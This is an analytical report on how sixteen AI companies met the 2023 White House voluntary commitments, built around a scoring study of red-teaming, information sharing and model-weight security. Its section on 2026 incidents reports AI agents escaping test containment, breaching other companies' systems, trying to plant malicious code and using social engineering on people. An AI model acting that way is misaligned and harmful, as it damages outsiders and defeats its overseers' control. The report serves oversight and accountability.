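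Silence is even harder to interpret. MIT Technology Review left Inflection out of its findings when the company declined to comment, while the Brennan Center's method would have rated it "not met" on everything. Inflection later described some real work in an email, including encrypted model weights and a bug bounty, along with several gaps, which suggests that neither treatment was quite right. The magazine's approach is fairer to a company that has merely failed to answer, but it lets a company avoid a bad rating by saying nothing.

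The reviews covered few of the later signatories. MIT Technology Review and MLex questioned only the original seven, and Transformer's examples all came from the same group. Apple signed four days after the MIT Technology Review article appeared. Palantir, one of the eight companies that joined in September 2023, gave the Brennan Center a pledge-by-pledge account, but the published report did not assess it.

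## The study that scored sixteen companies on thirty indicators

Unlike the journalists, Wang and colleagues asked the same thirty yes-or-no questions about all sixteen signatories. The four researchers, from Brown, Harvard and Stanford, answered the questions using what the companies had published. They gave a written reason for each of the 480 scores, so readers can check how a company got its total.

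The organisation Ranking Digital Rights has scored technology companies in this way since 2015, rating telecommunications and internet companies on how far they respect users' rights. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study of these ratings by Kogen, who read internal documents and interviewed companies and campaigners. Kogen found that the scores gave social movements information they could understand and get into the news. The closer model for the sixteen-company study was the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates AI developers on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. Rishi Bommasani, one of the study's four researchers, was the lead author of that index.

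### Turning pledges into questions

The researchers copied passages word for word from the White House text and turned each one into an indicator. The pledge on public reports produced seven indicators, because the text lists many things a report should contain. The pledge on bounties produced two, and the other six pledges produced three or four each.

Although the researchers copied text verbatim, they had to choose which passages to use. The main sentence of the seventh pledge lists five things companies will generally support. Four became indicators: trust and safety teams, safety research, privacy and the protection of children. The fifth, "working to proactively manage the risks of AI", has no indicator of its own, presumably because nobody could answer yes or no to it. Research on bias and discrimination has none either, although the pledge's headline mentions it.

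The copied passages also don't specify how much a company must do to earn a yes, so the researchers wrote a criterion for each indicator and refined the criteria as they scored and found disagreements. Most of the judgement in the study went into these criteria. For example, companies promised to help citizens understand "the nature, capabilities, limitations, and impact" of AI. To meet the criterion, an initiative had to cover all four subjects, continue over time and teach people rather than only ask for their opinions. No company passed, though a more lenient reader might well have passed one or two.

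A company gets one point or none on each indicator. Wang and colleagues argue that a narrow yes-or-no question leaves less room for subjective judgement than a graded scale. They accept that it loses information, since a company that nearly meets a criterion scores the same as one that has done nothing. They released their reasons with the scores, so anyone who prefers a finer scale can build one from those.

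### What counted as evidence

The researchers used only documents that the companies had deliberately published about themselves by 31 December 2024. They excluded press reports, leaks and outside analysis because they considered it fairer to let each company control its own score through what it discloses.

Under this rule, OpenAI received no point for a programme to detect insider threats. The reference beside that score is a 2024 article entitled *OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees*. It suggests that OpenAI was at least building such a programme, but it wasn't a disclosure by OpenAI.

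The search had three stages:

1. The researchers collected the main documents on each company's generative AI, such as model cards, technical reports, blog posts, usage policies and bug bounty pages.
2. They ran a script that queried Perplexity, an AI search service, once for every pair of company and indicator. The query asked what the company had done since the beginning of 2023 that might fit the indicator, and requested links. The researchers then read the linked pages themselves to see whether they were relevant.
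3. They compiled everything they had found for each pair and scored from that file.

The researchers supplemented their manual search with Perplexity, which they found better than search tools from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at turning up relevant documents they didn't already have. They reviewed hundreds of documents but don't claim to have found everything, because companies take some pages down and bury others several layers deep.

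Because the query started from January 2023, companies could earn points for things they did before they signed. Some of the evidence is even older, such as the 2022 source for Meta's education point, which is about a course Meta built with Georgia Tech. The scores therefore measure whether a company's published conduct matches the pledge, whatever the reason for it.

For indicators that concern a particular model, the researchers looked at one flagship model per company. OpenAI's was o1, Anthropic's was the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Meta's was Llama 3.3. For Palantir and Scale AI, they looked at software systems instead. Palantir's was AIP, its AI platform, and Scale AI's was Donovan, a product for military and intelligence planning.

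Some of the other flagship choices are debatable. The researchers judged Google on Gemini 1.0, although Google had released Gemini 1.5 earlier in 2024. They judged Microsoft on its own small model, Phi-4, although many Microsoft AI products run on OpenAI's models. Choosing a different model could change the answers on testing and reporting, because companies often document one model much more fully than another.

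### Deciding each score

Two of the four researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, giving a source and a quotation for every score. They agreed on about three-quarters of the pairs. All four researchers then discussed the remaining pairs and settled on a final score for each.

A score of one means that the search found company documents good enough to show that the company had done what the indicator describes. A zero means that the search found nothing or that the documents fell short, and the written reason usually shows which. A zero therefore isn't a finding that the company broke its promise.

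The researchers also gave credit for a good step even when a company's other conduct worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, although Wang and colleagues note that end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They chose this rule to treat all companies alike, since the pledge includes no standard for how much harm would cancel out a good step. But they admit that such cases made them question whether commitments this broad mean much.

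### From text to score: "empower trust and safety teams"

This indicator is based on the loose promise to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". Wang and colleagues use a much more demanding criterion. The company must explicitly identify a trust and safety team, and its documents must show that the team has what it needs to deal with risks such as bias and misinformation. According to the body of the paper, either adequate resources or authority is enough to show this, but the full list of criteria in the appendix requires both.

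Only Google and Inflection earned the point. Google had written that its trust and safety team carries out ethics reviews and impact assessments before a product launches. Inflection had written that its safety team may block malicious users and put safeguards in place.

Several companies came close to meeting this indicator. OpenAI had a Safety and Security Committee, but the researchers found no mention of a trust and safety team. Microsoft had a responsible AI council and Cohere had a Responsibility Council. Apple had a responsible AI team but had published nothing about what the team could do. Meta had teams building safety tools, but the researchers distinguished them from staff who watch for problems such as misinformation.

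These results reflect what companies disclosed about their trust and safety teams, so they don't rank the teams' work. Google and Inflection had each publicly described what their teams were allowed to do, and a company whose team has more power but no such description scores zero. The evidence rule also excluded information that might have supported a zero, such as David Evan Harris's testimony about the loss of his former teams at Meta.

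### How the companies scored

The average signatory earned about 53% of the points, or 16 out of 30. The totals in Wang and colleagues' table of individual scores are:

- OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%
- Amazon and Meta 67%
- IBM 53%, Nvidia and Salesforce 50%, Palantir 47%, Cohere 43% and Scale AI 40%
- Adobe, Inflection and Stability AI 37%
- Apple 13%

A few of these figures, including those for Palantir and Scale AI, are slightly different elsewhere in the paper.

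OpenAI scored 83% because the researchers found adequate documents for 25 of the 30 indicators. The score is not the share of its promises that OpenAI kept, which nobody outside the company could measure. Besides the points on insider threats, trust and safety teams and citizens' understanding, OpenAI lost one for not fully describing o1's limitations and another for not stating which uses suit the model. This information is among the easier kinds to publish, and twelve of the sixteen companies earned each of these two points.

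Anthropic finished one point behind. It earned every available point on five pledges but none on the eighth, which covers society's greatest challenges and public education. Google's points were spread more evenly, with at least one on every pledge.

Apple's four points came from belonging to the US AI Safety Institute's Consortium, reporting its models' capabilities, and publishing research on safety and on privacy. Apple signed the commitments only five months before the cut-off, so it had much less time to publish than the other companies. But several of its zeros had little to do with time. For example, Apple described its red-teaming in a technical report but didn't name the dangers it tested for.

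The nine companies between 37% and 53% are hard to tell apart. Only five answers separate IBM, at the top of this group, from Inflection, near the bottom, and a few borderline scoring decisions could reorder most of the group.

Their totals also include vacuous passes, which are points given because a pledge did not apply to the company. Eight signatories had no flagship model that made images or audio, so each received all four points for watermarks and provenance by default, which added 13 percentage points to its total. Palantir also received three default points on weight security, so half of its 14 points were given by default. Apple makes image models, so it did not get the provenance points by default, and it earned none.

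### Frontier Model Forum members and early signatories

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Amazon and Meta, the lowest-scoring members, scored well above IBM, the highest scorer among the other ten.

Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because Forum membership alone earned a company two of the thirty points, one for sharing information with other companies and one for joining a forum that shares information about risks. Without those two indicators, the averages are about 73% and 42%. The gap shrinks only from 34 percentage points to about 30, so most of it must have other causes.

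The Forum might help its members comply. Wang and colleagues note that it has published technical reports partly to help companies carry out voluntary commitments. But its members are all frontier developers, the companies for which the pledges seem mainly to have been written. They already had models to test and large policy teams to write about the tests before they joined. Amazon and Meta had been members for only seven months by the cut-off, which left little time for membership to change much.

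Companies that signed earlier also scored higher. The seven that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. The September group had about two months less to comply, out of more than fifteen, which can hardly explain the 24-point gap. Wang and colleagues suggest instead that the pledges fit the first group's businesses better.

These two patterns nearly coincide, because the July signatories were the six Forum members plus Inflection. Only Inflection can help separate the effect of signing early from whatever the Forum members have in common. It scored 37%, below the average for the September signatories. One company proves little, but its score doesn't suggest that signing early made a difference by itself.

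### The average score for each pledge

The averages below for all sixteen companies come from Wang and colleagues' 24 September 2025 revision of their paper. The last two columns are calculated from the same scores.

| Pledge | Indicators | All sixteen | Six Forum members | Other ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarks and provenance | 4 | 92% | 100% | 88% |
| Public reports | 7 | 64% | 81% | 54% |
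| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% | 75% | 43% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% | 83% | 35% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | 67% | 17% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 50% | 27% |
| Reporting of flaws by outsiders | 2 | 34% | 75% | 10% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 23% | 44% | 10% |

Default points for companies that don't make images or audio raise the highest average, which is for watermarks and provenance. Among the eight companies that do, the average is still about 84%, higher than for any other pledge. Default points also raise the lowest average, for weight security, but to a lesser extent. Without Palantir's three default points, that average would be 17%, and no company outside the Forum would have any points for weight security.

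The Forum members lead on every pledge, by widely varying margins. Their lead is largest on outside reporting, at 65 percentage points. Every member had either opened a bug bounty for its AI or extended an existing one to cover AI, while only Adobe and Inflection had done so among the other ten companies. A bug bounty works only if outsiders know about it, so the lack of a public document is stronger evidence that a company has no programme here than it is for security, where companies have a reason to stay quiet.

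The average score for each pledge hides large differences between indicators. All sixteen companies reported what their models can do. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, since a list of abilities also advertises the product. All sixteen also earned the point for joining a forum, and fifteen stated which uses of their systems they prohibit.

No more than two companies satisfied each of the five lowest-scoring indicators, which cover trust and safety teams, citizens' understanding, insider threats, sharing information with government, and red-teaming for every danger on the White House's list. Companies scored best where a single public act was enough or where publishing was good for business, and worst where they would have had to reveal how they work internally, give the government access, or cover a whole list of subjects.

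### Why red-teaming scores lower than it did in 2024

MIT Technology Review graded red-teaming "Good" in 2024, but companies averaged only 35% on it in the scoring study. Wang and colleagues say their findings largely agree with the magazine's and differ mainly in depth and detail. That seems fair for watermarks, which did well in both assessments, and for outside reporting, which did poorly in both, but it understates the difference on red-teaming.

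The two assessments cover different sets of companies. The six that replied to the magazine are the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. They average 67% on red-teaming in the study, compared with 17% for the ten companies the magazine did not assess.

The magazine's six companies also lost points. All six showed that their staff red-team their models, and all except Amazon and Microsoft also showed adequate testing by outsiders. But only Anthropic and OpenAI documented tests for every danger the pledge lists. The other four were each missing at least one, usually a test of whether a model can copy itself or of what it can do when connected to other tools.

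It is possible to work out roughly how much each of these things matters. Between full marks and the actual average of 35% there are about 65 percentage points:

- Adding the ten other companies accounts for about 31.
- The four Forum members' incomplete coverage of the listed dangers accounts for about 22.
- The missing evidence of outside testing at Amazon and Microsoft accounts for about 11.

"Good" was never meant as full marks, so this calculation shows only where points were lost. The wider set of companies explains only about half the shortfall. Even among the six Forum members, red-teaming ranks sixth of the eight pledges.

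The magazine seems to have credited a broad range of tests, while the researchers gave a point for coverage only if a company had documented tests for every listed danger. This standard is harsh, but it has a basis in the pledge, which calls for attention to every item. The researchers' scoring also reflected the apparent lack of self-replication tests at Microsoft and Meta, which Zach Stein-Perlman had pointed out to Transformer.

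The requirement for documentation affected scores most among the other ten companies. Six of them scored zero on red-teaming, though at least four (Apple, IBM, Inflection and Salesforce) had said publicly that they did some. The researchers gave them no points because they had not explained who did the testing, how it worked or what it covered. A journalist might well have accepted the same statements as progress. The 17% for this group therefore probably understates how much testing took place, though outsiders can't tell whether the undescribed testing was any good.

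The scoring could also be lenient. Companies outside the Forum earned only five points for red-teaming, four of which were for taking part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, a public event in 2023. That event took place before Cohere, Nvidia and Stability AI released the flagship models on which the researchers judged them.

For public reports, the contrast is reversed. The magazine wanted more work, but this pledge has the second-highest average in the study, at 64%. Four of its seven indicators measure whether a company describes its model's abilities, limits, and suitable and unsuitable uses, and companies earned 86% of those points. The other three measure whether it reports safety evaluations, effects on society and the results of adversarial testing, and companies earned 35% of those points. A reviewer who cared mainly about safety results could reasonably be dissatisfied with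 the reports.

The two assessments also used different criteria for security. The magazine found progress on cybersecurity, but the researchers gave credit only for evidence of measures that specifically protect model weights. By that standard, even the six Forum members averaged only 44%.

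## Testing before release and sharing information on risks

A company's red-teaming score depends on whether its own staff tested the model, whether outside experts did, and whether the tests covered every danger the pledge names. Those dangers are biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, a model's ability to use tools or copy itself, and societal risks such as bias. Wang and colleagues found enough published evidence to credit seven of the sixteen signatories with staff testing and eight with outside testing. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for covering the whole list.

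### Who tested, and for what

In this table, "no" means a company had not published enough by the end of 2024 to earn the point, though it may have done some testing.

| Company | Staff tests | Outside tests | Gaps in the listed dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic | Yes | Yes | None |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Tool use |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Tool use, self-replication |
| Nvidia | Yes | Public event only | Several, including weapons and hacking |
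| Amazon | Yes | No | Tool use, self-replication |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Self-replication |
| Cohere, Scale AI, Stability AI | No | Public event only | No evidence found on any |
| Adobe, Apple, IBM, Inflection, Palantir, Salesforce | No | No | Partial evidence or none |

The points for outside testing are a poor guide to which companies tested most. Cohere, Scale AI, Stability AI and Nvidia earned theirs only by taking part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, a public event in 2023. IBM worked with an outside firm to red-team its flagship model, Granite, and Salesforce ran two external exercises, but neither company got the point because they had not described how the testers worked. This seems backwards, because commissioning tests of a company's own model is closer to what the companies pledged than joining a public event. Without the event, only Anthropic, Google, Meta and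 OpenAI would have earned the point. Anthropic, for example, had used biosecurity experts, and OpenAI had set up a standing network of outside specialists.

Testing is part of Scale AI's business. The company has red-teamed other developers' models, including GPT-4, but Wang and colleagues found no description of red-teaming for Donovan, its own military planning product.

The largest developers' gaps were all in tool use and self-replication. Google lost the coverage point only because of a gap in tool use. Microsoft lost it because PyRIT, its framework for red-teaming generative AI, did not include self-replication. A framework's list of risks is weaker evidence than a record of the tests Microsoft ran on its flagship model, Phi-4.

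Anthropic's point for coverage looks generous. In explaining the score, Wang and colleagues mention national security, weapons, and trust and safety, but not tool use or self-replication. Elsewhere in their tables, they cite Anthropic's published results on hacking and on whether its model can replicate autonomously, but nothing on tool use. OpenAI's point is better supported, because the researchers found every listed area in the system card for o1.

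### Whether a hacking test can replace a self-replication test

Meta told Transformer in 2024 that it tested for autonomous hacking instead of self-replication, which is reasonable up to a point. To copy itself, a model would need its own weights, a computer powerful enough to run them, and a way to start the copy. Hacking could help with each of these, so a model that is bad at hacking is less likely to copy itself. But a model could also use a password someone had given it, or rent a server with money it controlled, without hacking. And because Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, a Llama model would not have to steal them. The pledge also lists hacking and self-replication separately, so Meta was counting one test towards two requirements.

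A point for coverage shows only that a company described tests in each area, not that the tests were thorough. Outsiders often could not tell how thorough they were because, as Grant Fergusson of EPIC had complained, outsiders did not know the results.

### The dispute over GPT-4o

The best-documented dispute over test quality concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. That July, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had fitted its tests for catastrophic risks into a single week. Before testing began, the company had already invited staff to a launch party. Three people familiar with the matter said members of the safety team felt pressured to rush the tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process."

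OpenAI did not dispute the week. A representative of its preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, said the time had been enough to complete the tests but admitted that it had been "squeezed". He described a good deal of preparation:

- The team held practice runs in the weeks before launch and had human evaluators ready in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.
- In April, company leaders including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, agreed to release an earlier version that the team had already tested if the results were alarming.
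- The team warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises OpenAI's leaders, that it would have limited time to do so.

OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners". She said it had carried out extensive internal and external tests to comply with the White House commitments, and had held back some multimedia features while safety work continued. She also said OpenAI would allow more time in future.

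The two sides mostly agree on the facts but disagree about whether a week of testing was enough. The pledge sets no minimum testing time, so OpenAI probably complied with its wording. The employees who complained had expected GPT-4o to pass, so the dispute is more about haste than about a known danger. The plan to fall back on an earlier version went further than the pledge, which does not make release depend on test results.

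Giving the advisers so little time is harder to defend, because tests are of little use if nobody has time to study the results. Jan Leike, who had co-led another OpenAI safety team, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His remark supports the employees' account of the company's priorities, though it was not specifically about the GPT-4o tests. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a former Google DeepMind researcher, said outsiders had "no meaningful assurances" that companies were faithfully following their internal policies.

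The episode could not affect OpenAI's 100% score for red-teaming in the scoring study because Wang and colleagues judged the company on o1, a later model, and excluded press reports. Criticism continued after OpenAI promised more time. About a year later, after reports that OpenAI was cutting the time it spent testing new models, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology said AI companies seemed to be "cutting more and more corners on safety", according to CyberScoop.

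### Joining a forum and sharing something in it

All sixteen companies met the information-sharing criterion for joining a forum, because it required only membership in a body dedicated to developing safety standards and best practices, and the US AI Safety Institute's Consortium qualified. Seven met the criterion for belonging to a forum that shares sensitive information about risks, and only two met the criterion for sharing information with government.

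Either eight or nine companies received the point for sharing information with other companies, depending on whether Scale AI is counted. The paper is inconsistent about this. Scale AI has the point in the table that compares all the companies but not in its own detailed table, where the stated reason is that its partnerships were commercial.

IBM and Salesforce earned this point for belonging to the AI Alliance, a group of companies and research bodies that promotes open AI development. Wang and colleagues required the shared information to be non-public, but they cited no private exchange when explaining these two scores. Inflection was involved with a different group, the Partnership on AI, and they denied it the point because they saw no sign of private sharing there. The points for IBM and Salesforce are therefore weak evidence that either company shared non-public information with a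 competitor.

The two points that each of the six Frontier Model Forum members earned through membership also need some qualification, because the members signed their formal agreement to share information on risks only after Wang and colleagues had stopped collecting evidence. They signed it in March 2025, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a year of earlier work with members' experts and lawyers to decide what members could share and to set up legal protections. During that year, the Forum also tried out briefings on material its members were publishing. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, which are ways to get round a model's safeguards, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies. Such warnings are useful, especially before publication, but this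 is little sharing to justify twelve points. Without those points, the average for the whole pledge would fall from 53% to 34%.

### What Forum members have shared since 2025

The March 2025 agreement covers three kinds of information:

- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks and data poisoning (corrupting the data from which a model learns);
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or to manipulate them;
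- "capabilities of concern", such as help with chemical or biological weapons, offensive hacking, and the ability of models to act autonomously.

This exchange comes much closer to the second pledge than membership of the Consortium does, because it covers both dangerous abilities and attempts to get round safeguards. It does not cover everything in the pledge, which also mentions trust and safety risks. The Forum limits the exchange to major risks to national security and public safety, so it would probably exclude a finding that a model discriminates against job applicants. At first, only Forum members could take part, which left out ten of the sixteen signatories.

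About a year later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve harmless or harmful ends. The Forum planned a trial of sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. The update does not state how much was shared, which members contributed, or whether any company changed a model as a result. Some secrecy is unavoidable because a public list of working jailbreaks would help attackers, but the Forum could publish a yearly count of warnings sent and acted on without helping them.

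Somewhat more public evidence exists about one use of the Forum. In April 2026 the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation", in which a competitor trains its own model on their models' answers without permission. OpenAI confirmed it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

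It is debatable whether this exchange serves the pledge. American developers warn that copied models may lack safeguards, such as those against helping someone make a deadly pathogen. But the developers also have a large commercial interest, because US officials have estimated that unauthorised distillation costs Silicon Valley companies billions of dollars a year in profit. Wang and colleagues gave credit only where the main purpose of sharing was AI trust and safety, so a strict scorer might well reject this case. Still, the exchange suggests that the Forum's channel works when members have a strong reason to use it.

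### Government access to models

OpenAI and Anthropic received a pass for sharing information with government because they signed memoranda with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024. The memoranda were to give the institute access to their major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. They are not legally binding, according to Jackson (2024) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, so either company could presumably withdraw without penalty.

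Wang and colleagues wanted a lasting arrangement through which a company volunteered non-public information. That excluded most of what companies ordinarily do with governments:

- Cohere and Stability AI had taken part in a forum on AI in the US Senate, but the companies had not initiated those meetings and the meetings were not continuing.
- Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and Scale AI sold services to federal agencies without disclosing what they told the agencies about their models.
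- Google mentioned conferences and other meetings but did not make clear whether it shared anything there that was not already public.

The researchers also did not count the Consortium, even though it belongs to a government body, because they found no evidence that companies shared non-public information through it.

Four signatories would pass today, up from two. In May 2026 the Institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for tests before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Of the three companies, only xAI never signed the 2023 commitments. The centre had also renegotiated the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported.

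The Frontier Model Forum still treats sharing information with government as optional. Its brief on information sharing and incident reporting (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) describes how a developer "may" tell an agency about a new ability or early red-teaming results. These exchanges can be informal and depend on what both sides think useful. This is close to the "work toward" wording of the 2023 pledge, though the brief also calls for clearer frameworks and legal protections to encourage sharing.

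In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners while officials built a framework for testing new models, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). This went further than asking for access, and Axios called it the first such request to an American AI company before a launch. The 2023 pledges leave the decision to release entirely with the company.

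### The incidents of 2026

Several AI agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools) attacked real targets during tests in 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had escaped containment during a security test (Reuters, 2026). GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* lists agents that broke out of test environments and into other companies' systems, and others that tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. The companies that OpenAI's agents breached included Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers.

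Anthropic's models were involved too. In early August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported "sustained, potentially harmful activity" by models from both companies against real people and organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that one Anthropic model used social engineering (deceiving or manipulating people) in the institute's tests.

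These incidents show that OpenAI and Anthropic test hacking and tool use together, with agents that can act on other computers. They also show why tool use belongs on the pledge's list. Wang and colleagues had found no evidence that Google, Meta or Amazon red-teamed for tool use at the end of 2024, and the incidents don't show whether those companies have started since. Nor do they show that OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with full marks for red-teaming, test worse than the rest, because a company that ran no such tests would have had no such accidents.

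Evidence on the other listed dangers is more indirect. The Forum's members exchange information about biological and chemical weapons and about autonomous models, which suggests that at least some of them test in those areas. The exchange does not cover societal risks such as bias, and the government's new agreements are for national security testing, so both put little pressure on companies to test for bias.

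The tests exposed dangerous behaviour, as they were meant to, but they did so by letting agents harm outsiders, so the containment was inadequate. The red-teaming pledge does not mention containment. Its drafters specified what companies should look for in a model but seem not to have considered that the testing itself could do damage. The incidents therefore do not put OpenAI or Anthropic in breach of the pledge as worded, but they are a serious failure given its purpose of making AI safe.

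The incidents also gave mixed evidence of how well companies share information. GovAI notes that the public learned of them only through independent research and voluntary disclosures by AI companies, the companies they had breached and government evaluators. OpenAI notified European Union authorities about the Hugging Face breach, but Californian officials said it did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. The investigations that followed were voluntary and limited in scope, though GovAI says they produced concrete lessons for building safer systems.

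Companies have since proposed new ways to share such lessons. In August 2026 members of Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 technology organisations, published a draft plan for reporting AI security incidents and near misses confidentially. The Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software, supported the plan and said no widely adopted framework for such reporting yet existed. The following month OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*).

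After the incidents, an Anthropic spokesperson said the field needed "stronger, shared standards" for building and securing test environments, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. All sixteen signatories had already promised to join a forum where they could develop and adopt shared safety standards, including future ones for red-teaming. In September 2026, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were planning another standards body, without government oversight, which they hoped to launch by early 2027.

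## Protecting model weights from theft

Under the third pledge, companies agreed to keep unreleased model weights in an "appropriately secure environment", limit access to people whose jobs require it, and run an insider-threat programme. Such a programme guards against theft or leaks by people with legitimate access, such as employees or contractors. Under the pledge, it should match the protection a company gives its most valuable trade secrets.

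The comparison with trade secrets makes each company's existing practices the standard, so a company that protects its trade secrets badly could protect its weights just as badly and still keep the promise. The phrase "appropriately secure" doesn't set a minimum level of security either.

### Why a company cannot recall stolen weights

A developer has no way to delete a stolen copy of its model's weights. While a model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can watch how people use it, refuse requests and close accounts, but it has none of these controls over a stolen copy.

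*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, explains that someone who steals a model's weights needs only two more things to use the model without restrictions. One is the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, which a thief might be able to work out from the weights. The other is computing power, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). By comparison, training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

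RAND knows of one leading model, and perhaps a second, whose weights have already leaked and cannot be recovered. It cites press reports about a model from Mistral AI and about Meta's language model, which leaked online in March 2023, four months before Meta signed the commitments.

Weights are also easier to protect than some other parts of an AI system. An engineer can memorize a model's architecture, but the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, so a company has a better chance of noticing or blocking a copy. Most people who work with a model don't need to read the whole weights file, so the company can give them software that lets them run the model but makes the weights hard to copy.

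### What companies had disclosed by the end of 2024

Wang and colleagues turned the three duties into three indicators. As with the other pledges, "no" means they did not find enough published evidence.

| Company | Secure environment | Insider-threat programme | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft, OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No |
| Google | No | No | Yes |
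| Palantir | By default | By default | By default |
| Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | No | No | No |

OpenAI had described research environments built to protect weights and an internal service, AccessManager, that controls who can reach them. Microsoft had described security controls for its models and said it logged access requests to spot anything unusual. Amazon had explained how it secures weights on its cloud service.

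Anthropic was the only company to earn the insider-threat point based on evidence. It had written that it was introducing two-party controls, which stop one person from acting alone. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, its plan for matching safeguards to a model's dangers, also mentioned an insider-risk programme.

The scoring looks least consistent on restricted access. To get the point, a company must restrict access to the weights specifically, not just to data or code. Inflection restricted access to data and code, and Cohere limited its cloud infrastructure and "other sensitive tools" to employees who needed them for their role, but neither got the point. Anthropic didn't get it either, because it discussed access tools in its policy without tying them to weights.

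Yet the only reason given for Google's point is that its access controls admit staff who need access for business purposes, with no mention of weights. Unless Google's own document is more specific than this summary, the researchers should probably have treated Google like Cohere, which would have given Google zero on the whole pledge.

Cohere also referred to SOC 2, a standard under which outside auditors examine a company's security controls. Wang and colleagues gave no credit for it because it does not specifically address model weights. That follows their criterion, but it means that all eight of the points not given by default went to companies' descriptions of themselves and none to evidence pointing to an outside check.

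Palantir received its three points because, to the researchers' knowledge, it was not a frontier model developer. They gave this reason for each point and cited no document for any of them.

Palantir got three points and Scale AI got three zeros, although the researchers judged each company on a software system. They may have treated the companies differently because Scale AI builds some models of its own, but they don't explain the choice. A "not applicable" rating would have suited Palantir better, since the White House text for the September signatories allows for companies' different roles.

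### What the zeros might mean

The low scores are only weak evidence that many companies protect their weights poorly, although that is the simplest explanation for them. IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce all sell security services to customers, and Wang and colleagues gave them no credit because the companies did not clearly state that they protect their own models in the same way. It would be odd if none of them did. Inflection also has three zeros, although it told the Brennan Center soon after the study's cut-off that it encrypted its weights.

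Meta's result is a little more worrying. Meta wrote that it intended to introduce insider-threat detection but gave no evidence of having done so, when it could easily have reported that the work was finished. However, the researchers give the same sentence about insider threats as their reason for Meta's zero on restricted access, so readers can learn little from that score about who could reach Meta's weights.

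Secrecy could also explain many of the zero scores, because details of a company's defences would help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but reply that at least one company met each indicator, so other companies could probably disclose more without weakening their security.

The reply is persuasive for basic facts. A thief learns almost nothing from being told that a large technology company has an insider-threat programme, because any competent thief would already assume so. But no company met all three indicators on evidence, so the results show only that, for each indicator, at least one company was willing to make the disclosure. They don't show that the disclosures were harmless, because the researchers did not examine whether attackers used them. The argument is also about what companies could publish, so it doesn't show whether companies that stayed silent are careless or just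 discreet.

A third explanation is that the pledge covers only unreleased weights, so it doesn't suit companies that publish theirs. Wang and colleagues judged Meta on Llama 3.3, whose weights Meta had already published. RAND leaves published models out of its analysis because protecting one copy has no value when anyone can download another. Stability AI also publishes weights. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that this helps others do safety research, but gave the company three zeros for weight security.

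Companies that publish weights still have reason to protect them before release. If the weights leak during testing, the company can no longer fix the model first or decide to keep it private. A fairer test would have covered how Meta guards a model in the months before release. Outsiders would have found that even harder to assess, since companies rarely say much about unannounced models.

These explanations can each apply to different companies. Poor fit best explains Palantir's results and partly explains those of Meta and Stability AI. For Apple, Cohere and most of the others, the published evidence doesn't show whether their security is weak or they keep it secret.

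### Five levels of security as a yardstick

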